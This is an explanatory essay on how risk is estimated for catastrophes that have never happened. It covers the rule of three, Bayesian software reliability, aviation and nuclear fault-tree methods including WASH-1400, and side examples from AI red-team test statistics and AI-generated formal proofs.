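# Safety decisions when the catastrophic event has never been observed

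## What a risk estimate can rest on when nothing has failed

Some safety decisions depend on the probability of a disaster that has not happened. An aviation authority certifies a new type of airliner before any has crashed. A government licenses a nuclear plant or a waste repository, physicists switch on a new particle collider, and a company releases an AI system more capable than its predecessors. People usually estimate the probability of an accident by dividing the number of past accidents by the number of opportunities for one. When there have been no accidents, the estimate is zero. Nobody believes that number, and it would be the same for a careful design and a careless one.

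For catastrophes that have never occurred, engineers and scientists have estimated the risk from other evidence, such as failures of single parts, near-accidents and specialists' judgement. Each approach needs an assumption to connect that evidence to the catastrophe, and the estimate's reliability depends heavily on how much the catastrophe differs from anything on record.

### Three senses of "never observed"

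An event that has never occurred in one system may have occurred in similar ones. The designers of the first US nuclear power plants had no operating record for such plants, but the Navy already ran reactors in submarines. Paté-Cornell (2025) recounts in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that those reactors were the designers' best source of experience. The usefulness of such data depends on how closely the two systems resemble each other.

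Some catastrophic events, such as a loss of human control over an advanced AI system, have never happened anywhere, so there is no failure data from similar systems to use in a risk estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of historical data as an obstacle to measuring the risk of losing control.

Finally, some catastrophes would be certain to wipe out humanity, so any living observer will find none in humanity's past, however likely they were. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) conclude that we should have no confidence in historical frequencies for such events.

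Epstein, in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, sorts unprecedented events by why risk analysts overlook them. Some are challenges that nobody had thought of. Some are odd combinations of familiar faults, as at Three Mile Island, the US reactor that partly melted in 1979. Others are easy to imagine but so improbable, and so lacking in examples, that analysts pay them little attention. An event that nobody has imagined gets no probability in a risk estimate. The engineering consultants Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a partial remedy, which is to add a category called "other" to the list of accident scenarios and give it a probability too. Analysts always have one piece of evidence about that category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet.

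### The zero-failure bound

A record with no failures gives some information about the risk, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of surviving one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long run without failure is very unlikely.

The zero-failure bound is the highest failure probability still compatible, at a stated confidence, with having seen no failures. At 95% confidence it is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

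(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to fellow surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and said it was valid for more than 30 cases.

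After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 1 in 330 at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or 4.6 million at 99% confidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, uses the same arithmetic in a table for software that already has a history of use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table, in which supporting a failure probability of one in 100,000 per demand takes 300,000 demands without failure at 95% confidence, or 460,000 at 99%.

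The bound is an upper limit, so it is a poor best guess. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson imagine a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests. The bound is 3%, but the true risk is probably much lower. For a single best estimate they propose 2/(5*n*), which gives 0.4% for 100 patients. They also warn against combining bounds. If an analyst feeds several 95% limits into one calculation, the result is more pessimistic than a 95% limit, and the analyst has not chosen how much more.

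The same formula applies to safety tests of AI models, in which testers send a model a set of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied it to the sizes of existing test sets. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 1 in 701. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts would pass the 520-prompt test only 0.5% of the time, so passing is strong evidence against a harm that common. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the model would pass 94.9% of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes it from a perfectly safe model, which would always pass.

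A risk estimate from trials without a failure depends on the trials being independent, their conditions resembling those of later use, and the system staying the same. Each of these assumptions can be false without any sign in the record.

The bound assumes that the prompts are independent, but testers often write them as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant tends to refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among prompts that share a template, each prompt counts as about 0.29 of an independent one. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones, and the bound rises from about 0.6% to about 2%.

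A mismatch between the test and real use is harder to fix. Kaur points out that if all the harmful answers come from a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up most of real traffic, a test with no failures puts no limit on harm in real use, however many prompts it contains. Some further argument has to link the test results to real use. Kaur also compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, though, and the distance between the test prompts and what real attackers type has not been measured.

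Daniels and Tudor, who work on safety-critical software, give examples in which conditions change. One program contains a counter that overflows at 65,536. It runs correctly 65,535 times, which would put the zero-failure bound at about 1 in 22,000, but it is certain to fail on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day. In a real case, the Ariane 5 rocket used software from Ariane 4 but had a slightly different flight pattern, with catastrophic results.

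Defenders of the statistics reply that a program's inputs arrive unpredictably even if the program is deterministic, and that testing should reproduce the conditions of real use. This is a fair answer to the mathematical objection, but it is hard to put into practice. The tester must know which conditions matter, and anyone who had known that the date mattered would already have fixed the bug.

Changing the system also ends a failure-free run. According to Daniels and Tudor, a new software version starts again from zero unless its makers can justify carrying over the old evidence. Finding and fixing ten bugs in 10,000 hours is not equivalent to running for 10,000 hours without a bug, even though both programs end with no known defects.

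### Two meanings of probability

A probability of "one in a million" can be a long-run frequency, meaning that over very many flights, one in a million ends in a crash. It can also be a degree of belief, a measure of how confident somebody is that an event will occur. Kaplan and Garrick thought that the two schools of statisticians who had fought over the word "probability" were both right, but were talking about different ideas.

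Kaplan and Garrick connect frequency and probability with the example of a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. If you mix the coupons and draw one blindfolded, your confidence that its number will be 632 or lower is what they mean by a probability of 0.632. A person who gives the same figure for a horse winning tomorrow has the same confidence, although that race will happen only once. Frequencies therefore define a scale of confidence that can also be used for single events. Kaplan and Garrick argued that a shortage of data is exactly when one has to use probability, in reply to the complaint that there are too few data to speak of it. However, two specialists with different knowledge can give different numbers, and for a very rare event, counting occurrences will not settle their disagreement soon.

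The 95% in the zero-failure bound is a frequency, meaning that a system exactly at the bound would fail at least once in 95 out of 100 such test runs. It is not the probability that the system is better than the bound. To calculate that probability, an analyst must also specify a belief held before the test, as Bayesian treatments of failure-free operation do.

Risk analysts also distinguish variability in the world, which they call aleatory uncertainty, from ignorance about it, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Paté-Cornell explains the difference with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of one in six, but nobody can predict the next throw. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities are unknown too. Throwing it a thousand times would remove much of that ignorance, but the next throw would still be unpredictable. When no failures have been recorded, ignorance is usually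 the larger part of the uncertainty. For example, 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a system that never fails and with one that fails on average once in 400 trials.

### Data in place of the missing failures

A count of disasters leaves out much of what people know about a system. Before the BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in 2010, there had been several near misses, but the count of blowouts at that well was still zero. In Paté-Cornell's account, the crew hoped that since no catastrophe had yet occurred, none would occur on their watch.

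Four methods make use of the rest.

A fault tree is a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Analysts estimate the event's probability from the failure rates of parts and human operators, which fail often enough for their failures to be counted, rather than from past accidents.

Precursor analysis starts from events that would have become accidents if further safeguards had failed. Its data are reports of these near-accidents and estimates of how likely each one was to become an accident.

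Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. The data are their judgements, which an analyst can test by also asking them questions whose answers are known.

Extreme value theory is the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, and analysts use it to extrapolate beyond the largest value seen. It requires a record of lesser extremes, such as the highest water level in each year when estimating the risk of a flood that has never happened.

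The methods also combine. A fault tree often has branches for which no failure rate exists, and specialists then supply the number.

### Risk thresholds

To use a risk estimate in a decision, somebody compares it with a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability of a given harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.

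Such limits are far stricter than a clean record can support. With the zero-failure bound alone, demonstrating a risk of one in a million per plant-year would take about three million plant-years without the event. Every industry with such a limit therefore relies on an argument that goes beyond its own operating experience.

AI companies have mostly avoided the problem by using capability thresholds, which limit what an AI system can do, instead of risk thresholds, which limit the probability of harm. For example, a company might require extra safeguards for any model that can give substantial help with building a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, but judged AI risk estimates too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. They also noted that a numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Two years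 later, Ziosi and colleagues found that the leading companies still used capability thresholds.

Whether a risk estimate should be compared with a threshold depends on the data behind it, the assumption used to extrapolate from those data to the unseen event, and how the estimate was later checked. People can easily forget the assumption once they have a figure to quote. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated probability, the figure is suspect. Suppose a calculation puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, in which case the probability is one in 10,000. The possibility of error alone then contributes one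 in ten million to the overall probability, 100 times the calculated figure.

The event's rarity makes an estimate necessary, but it also makes the estimate slow to check. Nobody can confirm a rate of one in a million years by waiting. People can compare the intermediate numbers, such as how often a pump fails or a near-accident occurs, with experience, or they can pool the operating years of many similar installations.

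## Aircraft software and the limit of one failure in a billion hours

The US aviation limit on catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour, often written 10⁻⁹. It expresses in numbers the rule, quoted in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013), that no catastrophic failure should be expected during the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type.

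The limit is fairly modest for a whole fleet, even though a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If one system fails at exactly the permitted rate, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure in that fleet is about 0.1. The figure corresponds to roughly 100 million flight hours, or nine hours a day for each aircraft. An airliner has many critical systems, and if ten of them failed at the permitted rate, the expected number of catastrophic failures in the fleet would be about one.

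Littlewood and Strigini describe the requirement as leaving out software faults. They argue that if the limit came from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it would have to cover every cause, including design mistakes, which are the difficulty with software. Engineers can measure how fast a mechanical part wears out by watching other copies, but software does not wear out. Its faults are in every copy from the first day, and each causes a failure only when certain inputs arrive. Engineers cannot add a safety margin either. A beam built for twice the expected load is safer under the normal load, but a program that handles heavy traffic may still fail on an unusual combination of ordinary inputs.

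### What a clean test is worth

Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much confidence a failure-free test can give. They assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that its chance of surviving *t*₀ hours is e^(−λ*t*₀). Their observer starts with no knowledge and treats every value of λ as equally plausible. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the observer's belief about λ after *t*₀ hours without failure. Its density is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). To find the chance of surviving a further *t* hours, they averaged over that belief:

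∫₀^∞ e^(−λ*t*) · *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half. The chance of another 10,000 is one in 11, and of another million about one in 1,000. A billion failure-free hours would therefore give only an even chance of a billion more. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) put the flying time of all the world's civil jets at about 50 million hours a year, so they would take about 20 years to fly a billion hours.

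The paper admits that nobody finds all failure rates equally plausible. The choice of prior matters less than it seems, because methods that use no prior belief, such as the zero-failure bound, usually give an answer within a factor of ten of the result under this assumption.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reaches the same conclusion by calculating how long a test would last. Its example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at the same time.

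Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Testers find the frequent faults early and then have to wait for the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

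Testing takes much less time for a system that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A flight control system reads its inputs ten or more times a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their earlier argument and accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the doubt now concerned the tests themselves, which need software that generates realistic conditions and a mechanism, called an oracle, that decides whether each output is correct. Running a simulator for billions of hours does not help if it never produces the dangerous condition, which is the problem Kaur raised about AI test sets.

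### Starting from a strong belief

Engineers seldom start from ignorance. They may know that a team has a good record, or that a new program closely resembles an old one. Littlewood and Strigini represented such knowledge with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act roughly like failures already seen and hours already watched. The chance of surviving a further *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure becomes

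[(*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]^*a*

They then asked what an observer would have to believe before a failure-free test of 1,000 hours to conclude afterwards that a program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In two possible answers, the observer has almost all of that confidence before the test. With *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837, the program's chance of lasting a million hours is 45.8% before the test and 50% after it. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 332,333, the chance starts at 49.9%.

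A strong prior belief is legitimate if evidence supports it, but for software there is little such evidence. Suppose a development method has produced *n* programs and all of them met the target. For someone who started out knowing nothing about the method, the chance that the next program also meets the target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one in 12 chance of missing. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the ten earlier programs are known to have met the target. Confirming that any of them met a limit of one failure in a billion hours would have needed the same impossible test.

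### Several programs in place of one

Engineers get very high reliability from unreliable hardware by installing several parts and combining their outputs by vote. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write different versions of a program from one specification. With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails only when at least two are wrong on the same input.

Butler and Finelli calculated how reliable this would be if the versions failed independently. If each version fails once in a million executions, the chance that two fail together is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. At one execution per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, compared with about once in 280 hours for each version alone. Without the assumption of independence, the same data are consistent with any failure probability from zero to about 1% per hour.

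Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven of every 10,000 inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Hardware engineers call a related problem common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once.

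This can happen even if the teams never talk to each other and make different mistakes, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If these failures were independent, both versions would fail together once in a million inputs. They actually fail together once in 10,000, because both versions' failures fall among the same hard inputs.

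A longer experiment would not show whether versions of the most reliable systems fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but the true rate is once in ten million. A 100-year test would probably show no shared failures, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments can refute independence when shared failures are common, but they cannot confirm it at the level aviation needs.

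### Certification without the number

DO-178, the aviation industry's software standard, sets no numerical limits for software errors because its drafters found no way to estimate the probability of remaining errors that they trusted enough. It gives guidelines on good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini summed up this position as requiring a very low failure probability but accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

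By 2011 people were drawing opposite conclusions from the argument. Some practitioners were dissatisfied with existing certification and wanted better practices, but they also wanted to drop the number. They thought nobody could estimate the probability of failure from design faults, so demanding an estimate wasted effort and tempted engineers to deceive themselves. Others defended existing certification, saying that because nobody could demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the standard was right to certify software without it.

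Littlewood and Strigini rejected both conclusions. They argued that a regulator choosing between two sets of practices has to judge which one leads to fewer accidents, which is already a judgement about probabilities, and that leaving out the number only hides this. They also complained that IEC 61508, which recommends stricter practices for more critical systems, had been in use for years and engineers still did not agree on what failure rate they could claim for software built to it.

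The operating record supports good practice more strongly than the theory does. Bishop took 10⁻⁴ failures per hour as a rate that testing can support, and assumed 100 critical systems on each aircraft. If the systems failed that often, civil jets would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was about 40, from all causes including pilot error. Even if critical systems had caused all 40, their average failure rate would have been about eight per billion hours. Aircraft software has clearly been far more reliable than its tests could show. However, the evidence for this came from flying the software, and an average over many established systems is weak evidence about a new one.

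Regulators can also rely less on software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for the UK nuclear industry that would bar safety analysts from assuming that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which a protection system has to act. Separate safeguards then have to provide the rest of the risk reduction.

Bishop proposed relying on repairs made in service to limit the number of accidents. Suppose that a program has *N* dangerous faults, that engineers find and fix a fault after any one failure with probability *p*_fix, and that a failure causes an accident with probability *p*_acc. If the fleet stays on the ground during each repair, the expected number of accidents over its lifetime is at most *N* × *p*_acc/*p*_fix. With one fault, a one in ten chance of a successful repair and a one in 1,000 chance of an accident, this limit is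 0.01 accidents. The failure rate does not appear in the formula, so an error in estimating it does not affect the result. Bishop conceded that the first passengers might run a higher risk than later ones, and that regulators did not accept such arguments. The method also depends on most failures being survivable, because the limit in this example would rise to ten accidents if every failure caused one.

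### The worst belief that fits the evidence

Since the answer depends so much on prior belief, a cautious assessor would like to assume as little as possible. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a probability that the failure rate lies below a certain value. Many complete prior beliefs are consistent with those statements, and the assessor uses the worst prediction that any of them gives after the test.

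Salako and Muhammad (2025) solved the general problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* and compared the result with an ordinary calculation, in which an assessor treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. That assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure to claim a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46.

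The conservative calculation used only part of that belief: the probabilities that the failure rate was below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. Within each range the belief could take any shape. The same claim then needed 46,861 demands, about ten times as many. About nine tenths of the apparent evidence in the ordinary calculation had therefore come from the assumed shape of the belief, which nobody had defended. After a single failure, the totals rose to 9,229 demands for the ordinary calculation and 52,320 for the conservative one.

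The worst prior belief is that a program's failure rate is low enough for it to pass the test but high enough to cause trouble later. An assessor who suspects something gloomier, that the program fails every time, will drop that suspicion after one success. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that, for this reason, treating all failure probabilities as equally plausible lets confidence build very quickly, even though it looks pessimistic.

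The method is limited because someone still has to supply the partial beliefs and because the calculation above assumes that demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results considerably. They also accept that the method cannot support a claim to meet a very strict target unless the partial beliefs are strong.

### Proof as evidence of no faults

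A mathematical proof that a program is correct could justify a strong belief that it has no dangerous faults. A program without such faults never fails dangerously, so if an assessor is 90% sure that there are none, the chance that the program runs for any given period without a dangerous failure is at least 90%. No amount of testing gives a guarantee of that kind, because the confidence it provides falls as the period being predicted gets longer.

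Strigini and Povyakalo applied this to the aviation rule. In their reading, 90% confidence that software has no catastrophic faults would by itself satisfy the requirement that nobody expect a catastrophic failure in the life of the fleet. The remaining 10% matches the 0.1 chance in the calculation for 1,000 aircraft. But a system that fails once in a billion hours would probably cause only one crash if it caused any, whereas a faulty program might fail on one flight in 100. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore also wanted some test evidence that the program would be fairly reliable even if it did have a fault.

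Failure-free operation then adds to the confidence. If an assessor gives a car's safety system a 50% chance of having no faults and the fleet runs for a year without a failure, the chance of a second year without one is above 80%, even under the worst prior belief. If the assessor starts at 90%, the chance is above 95%. A single failure invalidates the argument because it shows that the program has a fault. The paper treats this as a strength, because engineers do withdraw a supposedly faultless product after it fails.

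In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected little from proofs. A proof can contain errors, though they thought better tools would make errors less common. They were more concerned that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem at the time.

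AI has since made proofs far less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs cover the compiled code, which is what a processor runs. A computer checked the proofs, which largely removes the concern that their reasoning contains errors.

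EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that programs built around 239 test entry points exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs hold for every input under 64 megabytes, whereas a test can only sample those inputs. But the guarantee is narrow, because a library that exits normally may still return a wrong answer, and an application may use the library in ways that the entry points do not cover.

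The proofs also concern a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most computers have other processors, such as x86, which is harder to model. Eight days later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof covering the whole execution of an x86 program under Linux. The limitation to RISC-V may therefore be temporary.

Every such proof still depends on something that people have to trust. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that specify what the code should do and how the processor behaves. People have far less to inspect, but a mistake in those 26,000 lines could make a correct proof irrelevant to the real program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026),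 who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing the right specification has become the bottleneck.

Bugs do turn up outside the proved part. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a program proved correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The application code had no memory errors in 105 million test runs, but the tester found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run. Mistaken requirements are harder to catch. Bishop points out that if the specification does not match real-world needs, tests against that specification will miss the error too.

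To turn a proof into a probability, an assessor needs to know how often software fails despite having been proved correct. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected such figures. Without them, a claim of 90% confidence that a program has no dangerous faults is still a judgement. A proof also needs an exact definition of the property being proved. Engineers can write "never reads outside its own memory" as a formula, but nobody has an agreed formula for "never helps anyone to build a weapon".

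## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and fault trees

Unlike aviation regulators, who certified software without estimating how often it would fail, US nuclear regulators tried to calculate how often power plants would fail. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate the risk that reactor accidents posed to the public. Some officials doubted that anyone could do it. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one of them, Stephen Hanauer: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" About 60 people worked on the study for three years, and it cost about four million dollars. The resulting report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is better known by its report number, WASH-1400.

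The team was mainly concerned about a core melt, in which a reactor's uranium fuel overheats until it liquefies, because only melted fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity. US commercial plants of the type studied had run for some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a melt. The zero-failure bound from that record is about one in 67 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team estimated one in 20,000, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. That estimate was about 300 times lower than the record could support, so it depended almost entirely on the calculation.

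### From a broken pipe to a melted core

A reactor's core can melt even after the reactor is shut down. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive fragments in the fuel keep giving off heat, at first a few percent of the normal output, and water has to carry that heat away. If a cooling pipe bursts, emergency pumps must supply the water.

An event tree starts from a trigger such as the burst pipe and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. In a much simplified example with invented numbers, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. If emergency cooling works, the core survives. If it fails, the core melts, and sprays of water inside the containment building then either wash most of the radioactivity out of the air or fail too. The frequency of each outcome is the frequency of the burst multiplied by the probability of every step along the branch leading to that outcome.

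The multiplication requires a probability that emergency cooling fails, but the whole system may never have failed. Engineers therefore use a fault tree to calculate that probability from the failure rates of the parts. The tree's top event is that no emergency water reaches the core. Suppose the water flows from one tank through one valve, and then through either of two pumps, each of which could do the job alone. No water arrives if the valve sticks shut or if both pumps fail. Engineers draw this as an OR gate with two inputs, the stuck valve and the loss of both pumps. They put an AND gate under the second input because pump A and pump B must both fail.

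Probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the failures are independent. At an OR gate they add, very nearly, as long as they are small. If each pump fails one time in 100 and the valve one time in 10,000, then

P(no water) ≈ 1/10,000 + (1/100 × 1/100) = 2/10,000

Engineers call the minimal combinations of failures in a tree its minimal cut sets. This tree has two, the valve alone and the two pumps together. The valve and pump A do not form a minimal cut set, since the valve is enough by itself. The list shows where an improvement would help. The valve contributes half the risk, so a valve that failed half as often would reduce the total risk by a quarter.

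Putting this result into the event tree, and letting the sprays fail one time in ten, gives three outcomes.

| Emergency cooling | Sprays | Outcome | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core survives | About once in 1,000 reactor-years |
| Fails | Work | Core melts, small release | About once in 5.6 million |
| Fails | Fail | Core melts, large release | Once in 50 million |

Each probability has to reflect the conditions on its branch. A spray pump that fails once in 100 routine tests may fail far more often in the heat, pressure and radiation that follow a core melt. For this reason, Rasmussen's team used higher failure rates for pumps inside the containment building.

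The real trees were much larger. A typical fault tree in WASH-1400 had about 300 basic failures, 1,000 gates and 30,000 combinations that would disable the system. The event trees defined thousands of accident paths, and the team added up the probabilities of those that ended in a core melt. For pumps, pipes and valves, the team could use failure records from many industries, but people building fault trees for AI-assisted attacks have no comparable records.

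Human mistakes often mattered more than broken parts. The team estimated that a mechanical fault would leave a valve shut about once in 10,000 demands, but that in some circumstances an operator would fail to open a manual valve once in 100 attempts. If the valve in the example needed an operator to open it, the chance of losing emergency cooling would rise about fiftyfold. Maintenance matters too, since a pump out of service for one hour a week is unavailable 0.6% of the time.

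### When failures share a cause

Multiplying at an AND gate gives the wrong answer if one cause can disable both parts. A technician may make the same mistake on both pumps, or a flood may reach both. Suppose 5% of each pump's failures come from such a shared cause. Out of 10,000 demands, the shared cause then disables both pumps five times, and each pump fails another 95 times for reasons of its own. The chance of losing both is

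0.0005 + (0.0095 × 0.0095) ≈ 0.0006

The two pumps fail together about six times in 10,000 demands, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Adding a third pump lowers the risk only to about five in 10,000, because the shared cause disables that pump as well. If the failures were independent, the third pump would reduce the risk a hundredfold, to one in a million.

*Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) compares the industry's predictions with its accident record. It mentions an early prediction from 1966, when General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure of its reactors at one in a million per year because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years. That figure comes from multiplying the three failure probabilities, which assumes the failures are independent.

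Rasmussen's team knew that such estimates contradicted experience, and they put much of their effort into common-cause failures. They looked for parts that several systems shared, such as a single water tank, and for mistakes that would affect several instruments at once. Of the 22 safety systems they analysed at one plant, 17 had an estimated failure probability of at least one in 10,000, whereas some earlier fault trees had produced figures of one in 100 million or less. As a final check, they assumed that suspicious combinations of parts would fail as often as a single part. The results barely changed, but this check covered only parts already in the trees.

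### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the report, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven specialists under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) most harshly criticized a calculation of common-cause failure in control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core.

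The team had wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If rods failed independently, three would fail together once in a trillion times. If instead every rod failed on 1% of the occasions when one did, the figure was one in a million. Unable to calculate the true value, the team took the square root of the product of the two:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

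Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." The lower figure was absurdly small, and nothing suggested that the truth lay midway between it and the upper one. An ordinary average of the two figures is one in two million, 500 times the team's answer. The reviewers preferred an estimate based on experience. Testers had found the whole shutdown system out of order at a US-designed reactor in Germany, and one such failure in 659 reactor-years implied a failure rate per demand four to five times the one in WASH-1400.

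The group nevertheless called fault trees and event trees sound, and thought the regulator should use them more. They also accepted specialists' judgements as inputs where data were missing, provided the analysts labelled them clearly. But they rejected the stated uncertainty of a factor of five as too small, because the data were thin, the statistics poor and the treatment of common-cause failures weak. They could not say what the right factor was. The team had also studied only two plants and extended the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump shutdown that had cut one part of the calculated risk tenfold.

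Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. Common causes and unlisted accidents pushed the true risk up, and Lewis's group doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing. But the study also used cautious regulatory assumptions and gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise, which tended to make its estimate too high. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

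The reviewers disagreed about how much the missing accidents might matter. Some thought including them would raise the estimate by a small factor at most. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. His objection applies to any estimate far below the zero-failure bound, because the analyst has to be confident that nothing important is missing.

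Other critics thought WASH-1400 overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc., which had worked on the fault trees, argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the average risk was most likely 12 times too high. It agreed that the uncertainty was too narrow, by a factor of 13.

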